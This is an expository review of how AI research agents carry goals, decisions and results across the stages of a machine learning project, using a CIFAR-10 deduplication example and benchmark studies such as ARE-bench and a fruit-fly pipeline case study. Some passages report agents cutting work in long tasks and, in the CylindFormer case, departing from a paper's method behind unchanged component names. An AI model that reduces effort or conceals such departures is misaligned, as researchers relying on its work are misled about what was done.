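# Integration in AI research agents: carrying goals, decisions and results across the stages of a machine learning project

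## What a research project has to carry from one stage to the next

An AI research agent is a language model that does research with little or no human help. It reads files, writes code, runs experiments, examines the results and drafts the report. Many tests of research agents set one self-contained task at a time, but in a machine learning project, later stages, such as analysing the results, depend on decisions and results from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. An agent may do each stage well and still end with a worthless result because a decision, a file or a warning never reached the stage where it was needed.

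Integration means keeping a project's goal, decisions, files and results correct from stage to stage, and acting on them. It may be a distinct ability that some systems have more of than others, or it may only be the sum of other abilities, such as coding, careful reading and using long texts. The hypothesis that it is a distinct ability needs to be stated more precisely before any evidence can count for or against it.

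### Agents, context windows and sessions

A language model only turns text into text. To do research, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, files and memory and controls what happens next. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey of systems that do office, software and scientific work, defines an agent as the model and the harness together. The model outputs an action, such as running a script, and the harness performs it and returns the output as text. This repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. The agent's successes and failures therefore come from both the model and the harness, and the same model may do better in one harness than in another.

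At each step the model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, the window holds every message, every file the model reads and every command's output, and performance degrades as it fills. A long project produces more text than fits. The harness can then replace the working history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction, or start a new session, a continuous run of the agent that begins with no working history. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares working across sessions to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

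Only the files that earlier sessions left on disk carry over to the next. These files are called artifacts, and they include code, datasets, configuration files, logs, tables and drafts.

### A small project in six stages

A student could test in a week or two whether removing near-duplicate images from the training data makes an image classifier more accurate. This example project uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) defines two images as near-duplicates if they come from the same camera shot and differ only in later processing, such as a colour shift or a change of scale. The project's six stages are design, data preparation, coding, running the experiments, analysis and writing.

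Under the design, the agent will compute a perceptual hash of each image, a short code that is similar for similar images, and treat two images as near-duplicates if their codes differ by no more than a fixed threshold. It will then train the classifier under three conditions. The baseline uses the full training set. The cleaned condition keeps one image from each group of near-duplicates. The control removes as many images from each class as the cleaned condition does, but picks them at random, because a smaller training set could change accuracy regardless of which images the agent removed. Every run uses the same number of training steps.

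Each condition gets five seeds, for fifteen runs in total. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, and the plan has to specify which ones. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the random starting weights contribute much less to the variation in results than the way the data are divided into training and test sets. So each seed sets both the starting weights and the division of the 50,000 images into about 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. The validation images are used to choose which saved version of the model to keep. The final test uses ciFAIR-10, a version of the test set in which Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images. The agent may open it only when all fifteen runs have finished.

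In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicates from a training set of 5.2 million face images. Their best setting removed 15.44% of the images. They trained each variant with two seeds. For the random control, they removed as many images of each person as deduplication had, but chose them at random. They never used two further test collections to choose between variants.

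### What crosses each boundary

The goal is to find out whether near-duplicates within the training set lower accuracy on new images, and it has to stay the same across all five boundaries between the six stages. Everything else carried forward accumulates, so each row below adds to the rows above it.

| Boundary | Decisions still in force | Artifacts | Results so far | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
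| Design to data preparation | Clean within the training set only; hash threshold; three conditions; what a seed controls | Written plan | None | The hash will miss some near-duplicates |
| Data preparation to coding | Each group of near-duplicates stays on one side of the training–validation split | Fifteen lists of training images, with matching validation lists; removal log | Number of images removed from each class | Some classes lose far more images than others |
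| Coding to running | Equal training steps in every condition; one model and one set of training options | Training script; fifteen configuration files | A short trial run works | Trial outputs sit in the folder meant for real results |
| Running to analysis | Validation data choose the model version; the test set opens once | Logs; saved models; fifteen result files | Accuracy of each run | Which jobs finished, crashed or restarted |
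| Analysis to writing | Cleaning counts as a success only if it beats the random control as well as the baseline | Summary table; analysis script | Differences between conditions, with their uncertainty | Everything above that could change the conclusion |

Some of this information has to pass through stages that don't use it. The analysis has to take account of which classes lost the most images, even though the coding and the running don't. Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, simulated two classes and added duplicates mostly to one of them. In one setting, the accuracy of that class rose from 0.67 to 0.83, while the other fell from 0.85 to 0.61 and overall accuracy dropped from 0.76 to 0.72. Removing images unevenly could likewise shift accuracy between classes, and the result would be hard to explain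 without the removal log.

The goal can change between design and data preparation while its name stays the same. "Deduplicating CIFAR-10" can mean cleaning the training set, as in this project, or removing the overlap between training and test images. Barz and Denzler studied that overlap and did not look for duplicates within the training set. An agent that works from their list of duplicates will therefore address the overlap instead of cleaning the training set. The threshold for what counts as a duplicate can also change. Barz and Denzler found duplicates for about 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, whereas *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported about 8%, using a stricter rule that counts the same object in the same pose. If an instruction to "remove near-duplicates" doesn't include the rule for identifying them, the next stage may produce a different dataset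 from the one intended.

Suppose that, when a project moves from data preparation to coding, the new script reads the list of images to remove but ignores the validation lists and draws a validation set at random. The code runs, but near-duplicates now lie on both sides of the split. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, classes this error as data leakage because information about the held-out images has entered the training. Validation accuracy then partly measures memorization, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. A standard network that Barz and Denzler trained made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with duplicates in the training set, but had an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set.

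The number of training steps is easy to lose between coding and running. Suppose the script takes a number of epochs, or passes through the training set, and the agent launches all fifteen runs with the example command from the script's help text. If cleaning removed a tenth of the images, the cleaned runs get a tenth fewer steps than the baseline. The control gets the same cut in steps, so comparing it with the cleaned runs is still fair. Repairs made while experiments are running carry a similar risk. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts to repair a training run in *ARE-bench*, a set of tasks taken from researchers' real projects. Part of the loss, the error measure that training reduces, had stuck at zero, and the repair had to preserve the method of a given paper. Both attempts got training going again, but one used squared distance in the loss where the paper specifies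 plain distance, and departed from the method in three other places.

Between running experiments and analyzing the results, an agent can mistake work it has requested for work it has done. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent (2026)*, a case study of an agent that searched for better network designs, reports that the agent sometimes treated a turn as finished when it had only submitted a job, and mistook queued jobs for running ones. In the duplicate project, twelve runs might have finished while three are still in the queue. The folder would still hold fifteen result files, because three are left over from the short trial, and an analysis that averaged all fifteen would look complete.

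The last step is from analysis to writing. Suppose the cleaned condition beats the baseline by 0.3 percentage points, and so does the random control. If only the first comparison reaches the draft, the writer will credit the removal of duplicates with a gain that random removal also produced. Readers need similar context for Dias and colleagues' result. Average validation accuracy was 97.20% at baseline, 97.27% with cleaning and 97.18% under the random control. These are averages over only two seeds. A looser and a stricter threshold each gave 97.22%, and the cleaned model scored above the baseline on some held-out measures and below it on others. Their paper reports all of this, but a summary that gave only the baseline and cleaned accuracies would leave out the rest.

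### Research state

To continue a project correctly, an agent at a later stage needs the research state: the goal, the decisions still in force, the artifacts, the results and the known problems. Some systems store part of this state explicitly. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) keeps hypotheses, the conditions each hypothesis must pass, failures and pointers to evidence in structured files, whereas other agents leave them scattered through the conversation history.

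A later stage needs less information than a complete log contains, and needs it sorted. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) defines the state of a system as the task and user information, all observable events, the information acquired, the intermediate work, the state of the deliverable and the configuration of the harness. That definition suits someone who wants to reconstruct a run. In the projects behind ARE-bench, a task comes after 36 earlier user turns on average, and the summary of what still holds cites about 10 earlier requests. The project folders hold about 41 files each, and can include superseded drafts and files with misleading names.

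The state can go wrong in more than one way. The plan may never have included the rule for near-duplicates. The trial results in the folder were out of date. The script did not use the validation lists, although they were present and correct. A better memory would fix the missing rule and perhaps the outdated results, but it would not make the script use the validation lists. The definition of integration therefore includes acting on the state as well as keeping it.

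### Three claims about a distinct ability

To call integration an ability in its own right can mean three different things, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

The most modest claim is that whole projects fail more often than the scores on separate stages predict. An agent that gets each of six stages right 95% of the time, when given that stage alone with correct inputs, would complete all six about 74% of the time if the failures were independent. Only failures beyond the expected 26%, an excess called the integration residual, would point to something lost between stages. Running the same agent on the separate stages and on the whole project would test the claim. An excess of failures would support it, and would support it better if the excess shrank once someone gave the agent a correct statement of the research state at each boundary. The claim would be false if whole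 projects failed only as often as predicted. It would also be in doubt if the excess had a more ordinary cause, such as a stage that handles correct inputs but breaks down on the slightly flawed ones from the agent's own earlier work.

The residual also depends on where one draws the boundaries between stages, and there is no agreed way to draw them. Lin and colleagues use seven stages. YouRA and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) each use ten, but not the same ten. If coding and running are merged into one stage called "experimentation", the lost step count becomes an error within a stage, where a stage test might catch it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts failures into six stages plus a separate layer of eight cross-stage patterns, including goal drift and the spread of errors. Listing these patterns separately does not show that they have a separate cause.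 The paper also classifies failures by root cause, and in that classification failures that look different can share a cause.

A large residual might be the same for every system, in which case it would be a property of long projects more than of any agent. A stronger claim is that systems with equal skill at the individual stages differ in integration. Evidence for this would be agents that have matched stage scores and run in the same harness, but differ in their success on whole projects. The agents that do better on one project, such as image classification, would also have to do better on another, such as language modelling. If the ranking changes with each new project, or the gap closes when stage scores are matched more exactly, the claim would have little support.

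Psychologists spent years on a similar question, whether people have a "time-sharing ability", a capacity for doing two tasks at once beyond their skill at each task. The studies disagreed, and Ackerman, Schneider and Wickens (1984), in *Deciding the Existence of a Time-Sharing Ability*, judged the earlier data and analyses generally inadequate to settle it. One difficulty in such studies also applies to research agents. A pilot who flies almost automatically can hold a conversation while flying, and an observer might mistake that skill at flying for a talent for combining tasks. Similarly, an agent that codes cleanly leaves fewer error messages in its context window, and so more room for the plan. It would seem better at integration because it is better at coding, and a coding test that records only pass or fail could miss the difference in coding skill.

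The most practically important claim is that integration can be trained or supplied separately from skill at the individual stages. Damos and Wickens (1980) describe a suitable test for humans. If practice improves performance on combined tasks while performance on each single task stays about the same, the improvement may reflect a skill of combining them. An agent could be trained on long projects, or its harness could maintain a progress file for it. Either method would support the claim if success on whole projects rose while stage scores stayed flat, and if the gain carried over to unfamiliar projects. If stage scores rose enough to account for the gain, the simpler explanation would be that the agent had become better at research in general.

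Supplying a model with information tests something slightly different from training it to carry the information itself. If a progress file helps, information was missing at the boundary between stages, but the model may have been able to keep it without the file. The benefit may also be temporary, since harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these assumptions can become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. If a later model that is better at every stage no longer needs such an aid, integration has improved along with everything else, and the case for treating it as a separate ability is weaker.

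## Comparing the same stages done alone and done in sequence

To find out whether whole projects fail more often than their separate stages predict, someone has to measure the same stages both ways. For a project of n stages, let pᵢ be the probability that an agent gets stage i right when it does that stage alone, with correct inputs. Let qᵢ be the probability that it gets stage i right inside the project, given that it got every earlier stage right. If the project succeeds only when every stage does, the probability of end-to-end success, S, is a product:

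S = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and writing each qᵢ as pᵢ × (qᵢ/pᵢ) splits that sum into two parts:

log S = [log p₁ + … + log pₙ] + [log(q₁/p₁) + … + log(qₙ/pₙ)]

The log p terms add up to the log of the success rate expected from component skill. The log(q/p) terms add up to the integration residual, expressed here as a log ratio of success rates instead of a number of extra failures. The residual is zero if the agent does every stage as well within the project as it does when given that stage alone, and negative if it does worse.

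If five stages each have p = 0.9, component skill alone predicts that 0.9⁵, or 59%, of projects will succeed. If only 30% succeed and every stage suffers equally, each q is the fifth root of 0.30, or about 0.79. A drop from 0.90 to 0.79 per stage therefore roughly halves the project success rate. In natural logarithms, component failures contribute −0.53 and the residual −0.68, so integration accounts for somewhat more than half of the loss. Four stages at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.46 would also give 30%, so the total does not show where the loss occurred.

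### What else ends up in the residual

The residual includes every difference between doing a stage alone and doing it inside a project. Averaging can distort it even when there is no such difference. Suppose an agent has p = 1 at all five stages in half of its projects and p = 0.8 at all five in the other half. Its average at each stage is 0.9, so multiplying the averages predicts that it will finish 59% of its projects. But it would finish all of the first half and 33% of the second, or 66% overall. If the agent actually finished 59%, it would seem to lose nothing between stages, although it had lost 7 percentage points.

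The product of the average stage success rates can also be too high. Suppose half of a set of two-stage projects have an impossible first stage, the other half have an impossible second stage, and the remaining stages always succeed. The average success rate is 0.5 at each stage, so the product predicts 25% success, but every project fails. The shortfall looks like an integration failure, although component failures explain all of it. Multiplying the stage probabilities within each project before averaging over projects avoids both errors, but it requires the separate stages to come from the same projects as the full sequence.

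Measured values of q have a selection problem too. In the mixture of easy and hard projects, the hard ones drop out early, so most of those still on track at the fifth stage are easy. The agent gets the fifth stage right in 94% of the projects still on track, compared with an average of 90% when it works on the stage alone. This difference would suggest that the agent works better inside a project than outside one.

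The formula also treats an error at any stage as final. In practice, an odd result in the analysis can expose a fault in the data preparation, and the agent can go back and fix it. If each of five stages had a 90% success rate and the agent repaired half of its errors, the whole sequence would succeed 77% of the time (0.95⁵) instead of 59% (0.9⁵). These repairs could mask a real loss between stages. It isn't clear that they should be subtracted, though, because tracing a symptom back to an earlier stage is arguably part of integration.

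An agent that does one stage alone has a time limit, a short prompt and an empty context window for that stage. In a full project, all the stages share one time limit and one context window, and the prompt describes all of them. The agent may then do a stage badly because it spent too much time on other stages or because irrelevant instructions distracted it, even if the stage needed nothing from the earlier ones.

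Finally, whole projects are expensive, so studies run few of them. An agent that passes three trials out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. The largest difference that three trials per condition can show is three passes alone and none in sequence. If the condition made no difference, randomly dividing those six results between the two conditions would still produce this split one time in twenty. When no whole project succeeds, the logarithm of S is undefined, so the formula gives no finite residual.

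### Most steps right, few whole tasks

AstaBench, a suite of benchmarks for scientific agents, includes E2E-Bench-Hard, a set of 40 test tasks in AI and language-processing research that seems well suited to this calculation. Each task specifies a hypothesis, the conditions to compare and the measurements to make, and the agent has to deliver code, results and a report. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents AstaBench's creators tested in 2025 completed up to about 70% of the steps. Yet two of those agents, Asta Panda and Asta CodeScientist, finished only 3% of whole tasks, and the rest finished none.

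A constant failure rate per step would produce even this large a contrast. The tasks typically take 10 to 15 steps. With a 70% success rate per step, an agent would complete every step in 2.8% of ten-step tasks and 0.5% of fifteen-step tasks. The scorers, however, count rubric items, which are yes-or-no requirements such as "the agent ran a significance test". The tasks have between 8 and 17 items each, with an average of 12.7. For a task with the average number of items, a 70% success rate per item predicts a completion rate of about 1%. Three per cent of 40 tasks is about one task, so the 2025 results are no worse than multiplying the per-item success rates predicts.

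The same holds for a score that Li and colleagues reported in September 2026 for their own system, Qiushi Engine, running on a DeepSeek model. It met 416 of the 507 rubric items, or 82.1%, and completed 4 of the 40 tasks. If the system met each item independently at that rate, with 12.7 items per task, it would be expected to complete about three tasks. The developers chose the system's settings task by task, but they used AstaBench's own scorer, in which a language model checks each item against the report, the code and the output files.

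The agents may still have lost information between steps. The 70% and the 82% were both measured inside whole projects, so they correspond to q rather than p. If an agent forgot halfway through that the plan called for five repeated runs, the omission would lower its item score, and the product would still match the number of complete tasks.

Failures also cluster within tasks, so the assumption that they are independent does not hold. One task, on extracting medication details from clinical text, specified the models GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, and the agent failed several items because neither was available to it. At any given item score, this clustering raises the share of tasks completed in full, because the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks.

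Qiushi Engine most often missed items on repeated runs and statistical support, falling short in 16 of the 40 tasks. It fell short in 8 on ablations and sensitivity analyses, which remove or vary parts of a method to see what each contributes. Li and colleagues suggest that such work comes late and gets cut when steps or time run short. That may be true of some runs, but 37 of the 40 ended normally, without reaching the step limit, and token use had almost no correlation with score (0.001). One run met every item with 15.2 million tokens, while another met two thirds with 103.2 million. The agent may have lost track of a requirement or decided that it had done enough, and the item scores would be the same in either case.

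### Seven stages of a fly experiment

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the residual directly. The researchers gave coding agents the same stages separately and in sequence. The overall task is to determine, from raw video of about ten fruit flies at a time, whether perturbing chosen nerve cells with light changes how long a walking fly keeps each foot on the ground.

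Seven stages lead from the video to the answer. Body tracking follows each fly from frame to frame. Registration converts the positions to millimetres from the centre of the arena. Keypoint tracking trains a network to locate 21 points on a fly's body, including the leg tips. Feature computation turns the tracks into measures such as speed. A classifier then marks the frames in which a fly is walking, and gait segmentation divides each leg's movement into swing, with the foot lifted, and stance, with the foot down. The last stage runs the statistical tests for ten genetic lines of flies. Each stage takes 447 lines of code on average.

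Horstmann and colleagues ran three trials per condition. They tested each stage alone with four combinations of model and harness. They tested two of these, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, on the whole pipeline. One version of the whole task supplied the raw data and all the stage instructions. Another stated only the scientific goal and left the agent to work out the stages.

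No agent passed body tracking in any of the twelve trials of that stage alone. With one p at zero, the product is zero, so component skill alone predicts that every whole project will fail. All of them did fail, but because this was predicted, it is no evidence of a residual. The informative comparison covers three stages that Horstmann and colleagues could score without relying on the agent's earlier output. The table gives the number of passes out of three, with the average score in brackets. A score of 1 generally marks the passing level, but registration can average well above 1 and still fail because at least 95% of the videos must meet every criterion.

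| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, in sequence | Codex, alone | Codex, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 2 (1.928) | 0 (1.918) | 3 (1.999) | 1 (1.948) |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 (1.376) | 1 (0.702) | 3 (1.355) | 0 (0.247) |
| Walking classifier | 3 (2.281) | 2 (1.139) | 2 (1.167) | 1 (1.123) |

The two agents together passed 16 of 18 trials (89%) when the stages were done alone and 5 of 18 (28%) when they were done in sequence. This is a much larger drop in the pass rate per stage than in the worked example, where it fell from 90% to 79%. However, the 18 results in sequence come from only six runs, so they are not independent, and the registration scores hardly changed even though fewer trials passed. The fall in the other two stages is more convincing. It also depends little on the choice of pass mark, since doubling the tolerances left 92% of the verdicts unchanged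 across all 96 trials in the study.

Much of the fall in scores comes from models that Horstmann and colleagues could not evaluate. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking-classifier models from the six runs did not follow the interface specified in the prompt. The agents did not make these basic formatting errors when they did the stages alone with the same instructions. The errors have a large effect on the averages. Codex's classifier averaged 1.123 in sequence, with a standard deviation of 1.946. Since scores cannot be negative, the three results must have been two zeros and one score of about 3.4. The one working classifier therefore scored higher than any that Codex built in the single-stage trials.

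The solutions in the long task were also simpler. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer epochs. Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used in every trial of the keypoint stage on its own. The walking classifiers lacked features computed over a moving window of frames, which every classifier built alone had included.

For the last stage, the statistical tests, Horstmann and colleagues kept the scripts the agents had written during the project but replaced the agents' earlier outputs with correct ones, a step few studies take. The score is the share of the ten genetic lines for which the script gets all six significance results right, one for each combination of two walking speeds and three thresholds.

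| Condition for the last stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.000 | 0.733 |
| In sequence | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| In sequence, with correct body tracking | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| In sequence, with all earlier outputs correct | 0.933 | 0.833 |

The bottom row gives the measured q for the last stage, which is close to p. Given correct inputs, the scripts from the long task did about as well as the scripts the agents wrote in isolation. Horstmann and colleagues attribute Claude Code's remaining shortfall partly to weaknesses in its last stage. But two of its three trials passed, which requires all ten lines to be right, so the shortfall comes from two lines in a single trial, too little evidence to support a conclusion.

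Nearly all of the fall from 1.000 to 0.467 therefore comes from bad data reaching the last stage. Correct body tracking barely helped, so other stages also contributed bad data. Integration did not necessarily cause this, because both agents also failed gait segmentation in all three trials when they did that stage alone, and its output feeds directly into the statistical tests. Even if they had done every stage as well in sequence as they did alone, they would have passed poor data to the last stage.

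A score of 0.467 also overstates how well the agents did. Over the twelve end-to-end trials, six with each version of the prompt, the agents identified only 1 of the 48 lines with significant effects. If each trial had four such lines, a script that always reported "no effect" would be right about the other six lines and score 0.6, more than either agent averaged.

The agents could have offset some of these losses by recovering from their mistakes, but they were poor at it. In one run with the shorter prompt, Claude Code noticed errors in the swing and stance phases and correctly suspected that they were caused by the keypoint tracker ignoring which way a fly was facing. It then inspected two test images, misread both, and based its next edit on the misreading. On every task in the study where agents inspected images, doing so led to a failure more often than to an improvement.

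### Lost between stages, or less effort on each

Horstmann and colleagues hypothesize that the work was weaker in the long task because the agents had difficulty managing long tasks and retrieving information from long contexts. Their usage records suggest another possible explanation, since each agent wrote less than half as much when it did the same seven stages as one pipeline. The averages for the seven separate stages add up to 197,000 output tokens for Claude Code and 184,000 for Codex, compared with averages of 89,000 and 70,000 for the whole pipeline with full instructions. Some of this reduction is legitimate, because one project needs only one set-up and can share code, but the missing augmentation and shorter training are reductions in the work itself.

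Running out of time is an unlikely reason. In the version with the shorter prompt, the limit was 24 hours, and Claude Code used 7.1 hours on average and Codex 0.6. The agents could still have skipped work because they misjudged the time. In one of these runs, Claude Code mistook processor time summed over many cores for elapsed time, concluded that a training job had been running for 7.6 hours, and stopped it after 11 minutes. Later in the same run, it tried to end a script with a command that also matched its own process, which ended the session. This happened because the harness had put the whole prompt, including the script's name, in the command that launched the agent. Longer projects give more opportunities for such accidents, which lower q without any loss of research state.

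The affected stages are also evidence against a loss between stages. The keypoint network and the walking classifier train on labelled data supplied with the task and need nothing from body tracking or registration, so an agent that trains a weaker network has not lost a result or decision from an earlier stage.

The broken interfaces are more plausibly failures of integration. The agent read a requirement at the start and had to apply it when saving the model hours later, which would have taken almost no effort. However, an agent that does a stage alone has only one model to submit and fewer formats to confuse, so the length of the instructions could be enough to explain the errors.

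One way to separate the explanations would be to give an agent seven unrelated stages, each with correct inputs, in a single prompt and session. If performance fell as much as it did in the fly pipeline, the cause would be the amount of work rather than the links between stages. Another way would be to keep the links but require the agent to put as much effort into each stage as it does when doing that stage alone. Horstmann and colleagues ran neither test. Their study is good evidence that agents do the same stages worse inside a long task, and judging by the details they report, reduced effort per stage explains the simpler models better than lost research state does.

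### The same measurement on two-step questions

These controls take far fewer resources to run when the whole task is one short question. In 2023 Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions for which a model gets both steps right separately, minus the share it gets right when one question combines them. Because the steps and the whole task come from the same question, the measure avoids the error of multiplying averages.

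*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares performance on separate and combined steps in Bamboogle, an older set of two-step factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 67.2% of the first steps and 73.6% of the second steps right. Multiplying these rates, which assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the other, predicts 49.5% on the combined questions. The model got 55.2%, which would suggest that combining the steps helped. But it also got both steps of the same question right separately in 55.2% of cases, so there was no gap between doing the steps alone and doing them together.

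AgentCoMa is a set of 260 questions, 180 of them for testing. Each requires a common-sense choice and then one arithmetic step. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment. The first step is to identify the electrical items, and the second is to add up the drill, the cords and the blower. Alazraki and colleagues found that 16 representative models, on average, got both steps right in 80% of cases when asked them separately, but got the combined question right in 51%. They also tested 45 people, none of whom saw both a combined question and its parts. These people got both separate steps right 78.9% of the time and the combined questions right 82.8% of the time.

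The amount of work cannot explain this gap, and length explains only part of it. The arithmetic questions were already slightly longer than the combined ones. Alazraki and colleagues lengthened the common-sense questions to match by adding the numbers that only the arithmetic needs. Accuracy on these questions fell only from 95.6% to 93.3% for Mixtral, the largest of the models, but from 81.1% to 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Multiplying Llama's lower score by its arithmetic score gives 53% for getting both steps right, compared with 68% using the original common-sense questions and 33% on the combined questions. Irrelevant numbers could therefore account for nearly half of Llama's gap but almost none of Mixtral's. Prompting the models to write and answer their own follow-up questions first also helped little, leaving an average gap of 27 points.

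The gap depends on which kinds of steps are combined. It averaged about one point on Bamboogle, where both steps are factual, and less than one on MultiArith, where both are arithmetic. Alazraki and colleagues found signs that questions mixing arithmetic and common sense are rare in the models' training data. In the two models whose internal activity they examined, these questions mostly activated neurons associated with arithmetic and few associated with common sense. Two small models are weak evidence for a general explanation. If this explanation is right, the gap reflects unfamiliarity with a particular mixture rather than a general weakness at combining steps. Research projects mix kinds of work at every boundary between stages, so an agent could have the same trouble there, but training on many such projects might remove it.

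In AgentCoMa, two systems also performed about equally well on the separate steps but differed on the combined questions, which would suggest that combining steps is a distinct ability. Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 Reasoning got both steps right in 90.0% and 91.7% of the test questions, but scored 73.3% and 62.2% on the combined questions. On the 80 development questions, their combined scores were 76.2% and 60.0%, again with nearly equal scores for both steps. If Llama were better at combining steps in general, Phi should also have shown a gap on Bamboogle. Neither model did, so Llama's advantage may be confined to questions that mix common sense with arithmetic.

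## Keeping to earlier decisions in a project already under way

In the fly-neuroscience study, the agents started from raw data and did every earlier stage themselves. In everyday research, an agent often joins partway through, when someone asks it to fix a script or add a table. The request is usually short because the researcher assumes the agent will keep to decisions already made. Lin and colleagues built ARE-bench, published in November 2026, to test whether agents do this.

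### How ARE-bench is built

Lin and colleagues recruited researchers and collected their sessions with AI agents and their project folders. For each task, they picked one request from a session and cut the session just before the agent's reply. They then replayed the recorded file operations to restore the folder to its state at that point, without tidying it. In 65.3% of the tasks, the folder contains files that an agent wrote earlier in the session.

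The agent under test receives this folder and an instruction of about 1,700 characters in three parts. "Background" summarizes the earlier requests that are still in force. "Requirements" contains the current request, the places to save the results and any stated conditions for accepting them. "Environment" lists the tools and limits. Each of the 75 tasks is a single step in a project. Tasks have an average of 2.5 files or other deliverables.

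A language model, GLM-5.3, scores the agent's work against yes-or-no checks that the agent never sees. There are 1,173 checks in total, an average of 15.6 per task. Some come directly from the request, and others cover requirements that a competent researcher would infer from the project's history and files. Lin and colleagues used the researchers' later complaints to find unstated requirements, but kept a check only if an agent could have inferred the requirement at the cut. The checks do not prescribe an implementation, so any valid solution passes.

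From these checks Lin and colleagues calculate two scores over the N tasks:

strict success = (number of tasks in which every check passes) / N

item success = (sum over tasks of the share of checks that pass) / N

If an agent passes ten out of ten checks on one task and nine out of ten on another, its item success is 95% and its strict success is 50%.

Seven models attempted every task three times, for 225 runs per model. GPT-6.1-Sol did best, with 92.7% item success and 66.2% strict success, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 90.2% and 56.9%. The other five had item success between 79.7% and 89.3%, but strict success between 25.8% and 39.6%. GPT-6.1-Sol ran in the Codex harness and the rest in Claude Code, so its lead may come partly from the harness.

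As on AstaBench, failed checks cluster in the same runs. If GPT-6.1-Sol failed checks independently, it would complete only about 31% of tasks, which average 15.6 checks each. In 47 of its 76 failed runs, it missed only one or two checks.

### A repair that changed the method

One agent replaced plain distance with squared distance while repairing the training of CylindFormer, a method that works out where a camera was by matching its photograph to a three-dimensional scan of the scene. The official code repository contained only a README file, so the researcher and an agent were rebuilding the method from the paper, which is in the folder. The loss was stuck, and training was slow, at about 28 seconds per step. The task begins with the researcher's fourth message, which asked for a repair.

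Training resumed after both repairs. In one, the agent rewrote the loss in a numerically stable form, removed some slow loops and passed all 20 checks. In the other, it passed only 16, and two of the four failures came from replacing the distance in the loss with the squared distance. The loss compares learned descriptions of image patches and scan patches. It should pull matching pairs together until they are 0.1 apart and push other pairs away until they are 1.4 apart. The agent left these limits unchanged when it squared the distance. Squared distances of 0.1 and 1.4 correspond to distances of 0.32 and 1.18, so the new loss allows looser matches and less separation between other pairs. The agent used this loss for both coarse and fine matching, and so failed a check on each.

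Another failure was in the training labels that mark which patches match. Under the paper's rule, two patches match if they overlap by more than 30% both in the image and in space. They don't match if both overlaps are below 20%, and training ignores the cases in between. The agent's code replaced the two overlap tests with a single ratio. The remaining failure was a mismatch between two coordinate systems, which pushed some samples to the edge of the image grid.

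DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed differently in a separate run of the same task. The paper's method uses KPConv, a network layer that describes each point in a scan using the points around it. DeepSeek's code has a component named KPConv, but it processes each point on its own. Someone who read only the component names would conclude the method was intact, unless the agent disclosed the change.

Lin and colleagues did not measure whether the four faults in the 16-check run made the final camera positions less accurate. The agent may not have introduced them all, because some may already have been in the existing code, which the instruction told it to check. Either way, the instruction restated the decision to follow the paper, so the agent did not need to remember it but did need to work out what it meant for the code it was repairing.

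### Why strict success falls when checks are added

To find out how much such requirements matter, Lin and colleagues sorted the checks by source. A narrow set covers the request and general professional norms, and a wider set adds requirements from the project's history and files. They rescored the same runs without changing any verdicts and compared three models, all run in Claude Code, that were level on the narrow set.

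| Model | Strict success, narrow set | With history and files added | All checks | Runs that passed the narrow set but failed on history or files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 66 of 156 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% | 85 of 156 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 93 of 157 |

The fall from about 69% proves little, because adding checks usually lowers strict success and can never raise it. In the CylindFormer task, 15 of the 20 checks come from the paper or the earlier conversation, and the other 5 come from the request or general expectations. An agent with a 95% chance of passing any check, whatever its source, would pass all 5 in 77% of runs and all 20 in 36%, which is about as large a fall as the three models show.

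The gap between the models on the wider set is better evidence. DeepSeek and Kimi are 0.4 percentage points apart on the narrow set and 11.6 points apart on the wider one. If the added checks measured the same thing as the narrow set, the two models should have stayed roughly level. Variation between repeated runs does not easily explain the gap, since the standard deviations between rounds on the full set were 3.9 points for DeepSeek and 2.3 for Kimi. But the gap amounts to 26 runs out of 225, which nine tasks could account for, so a different 75 tasks might give a smaller gap.

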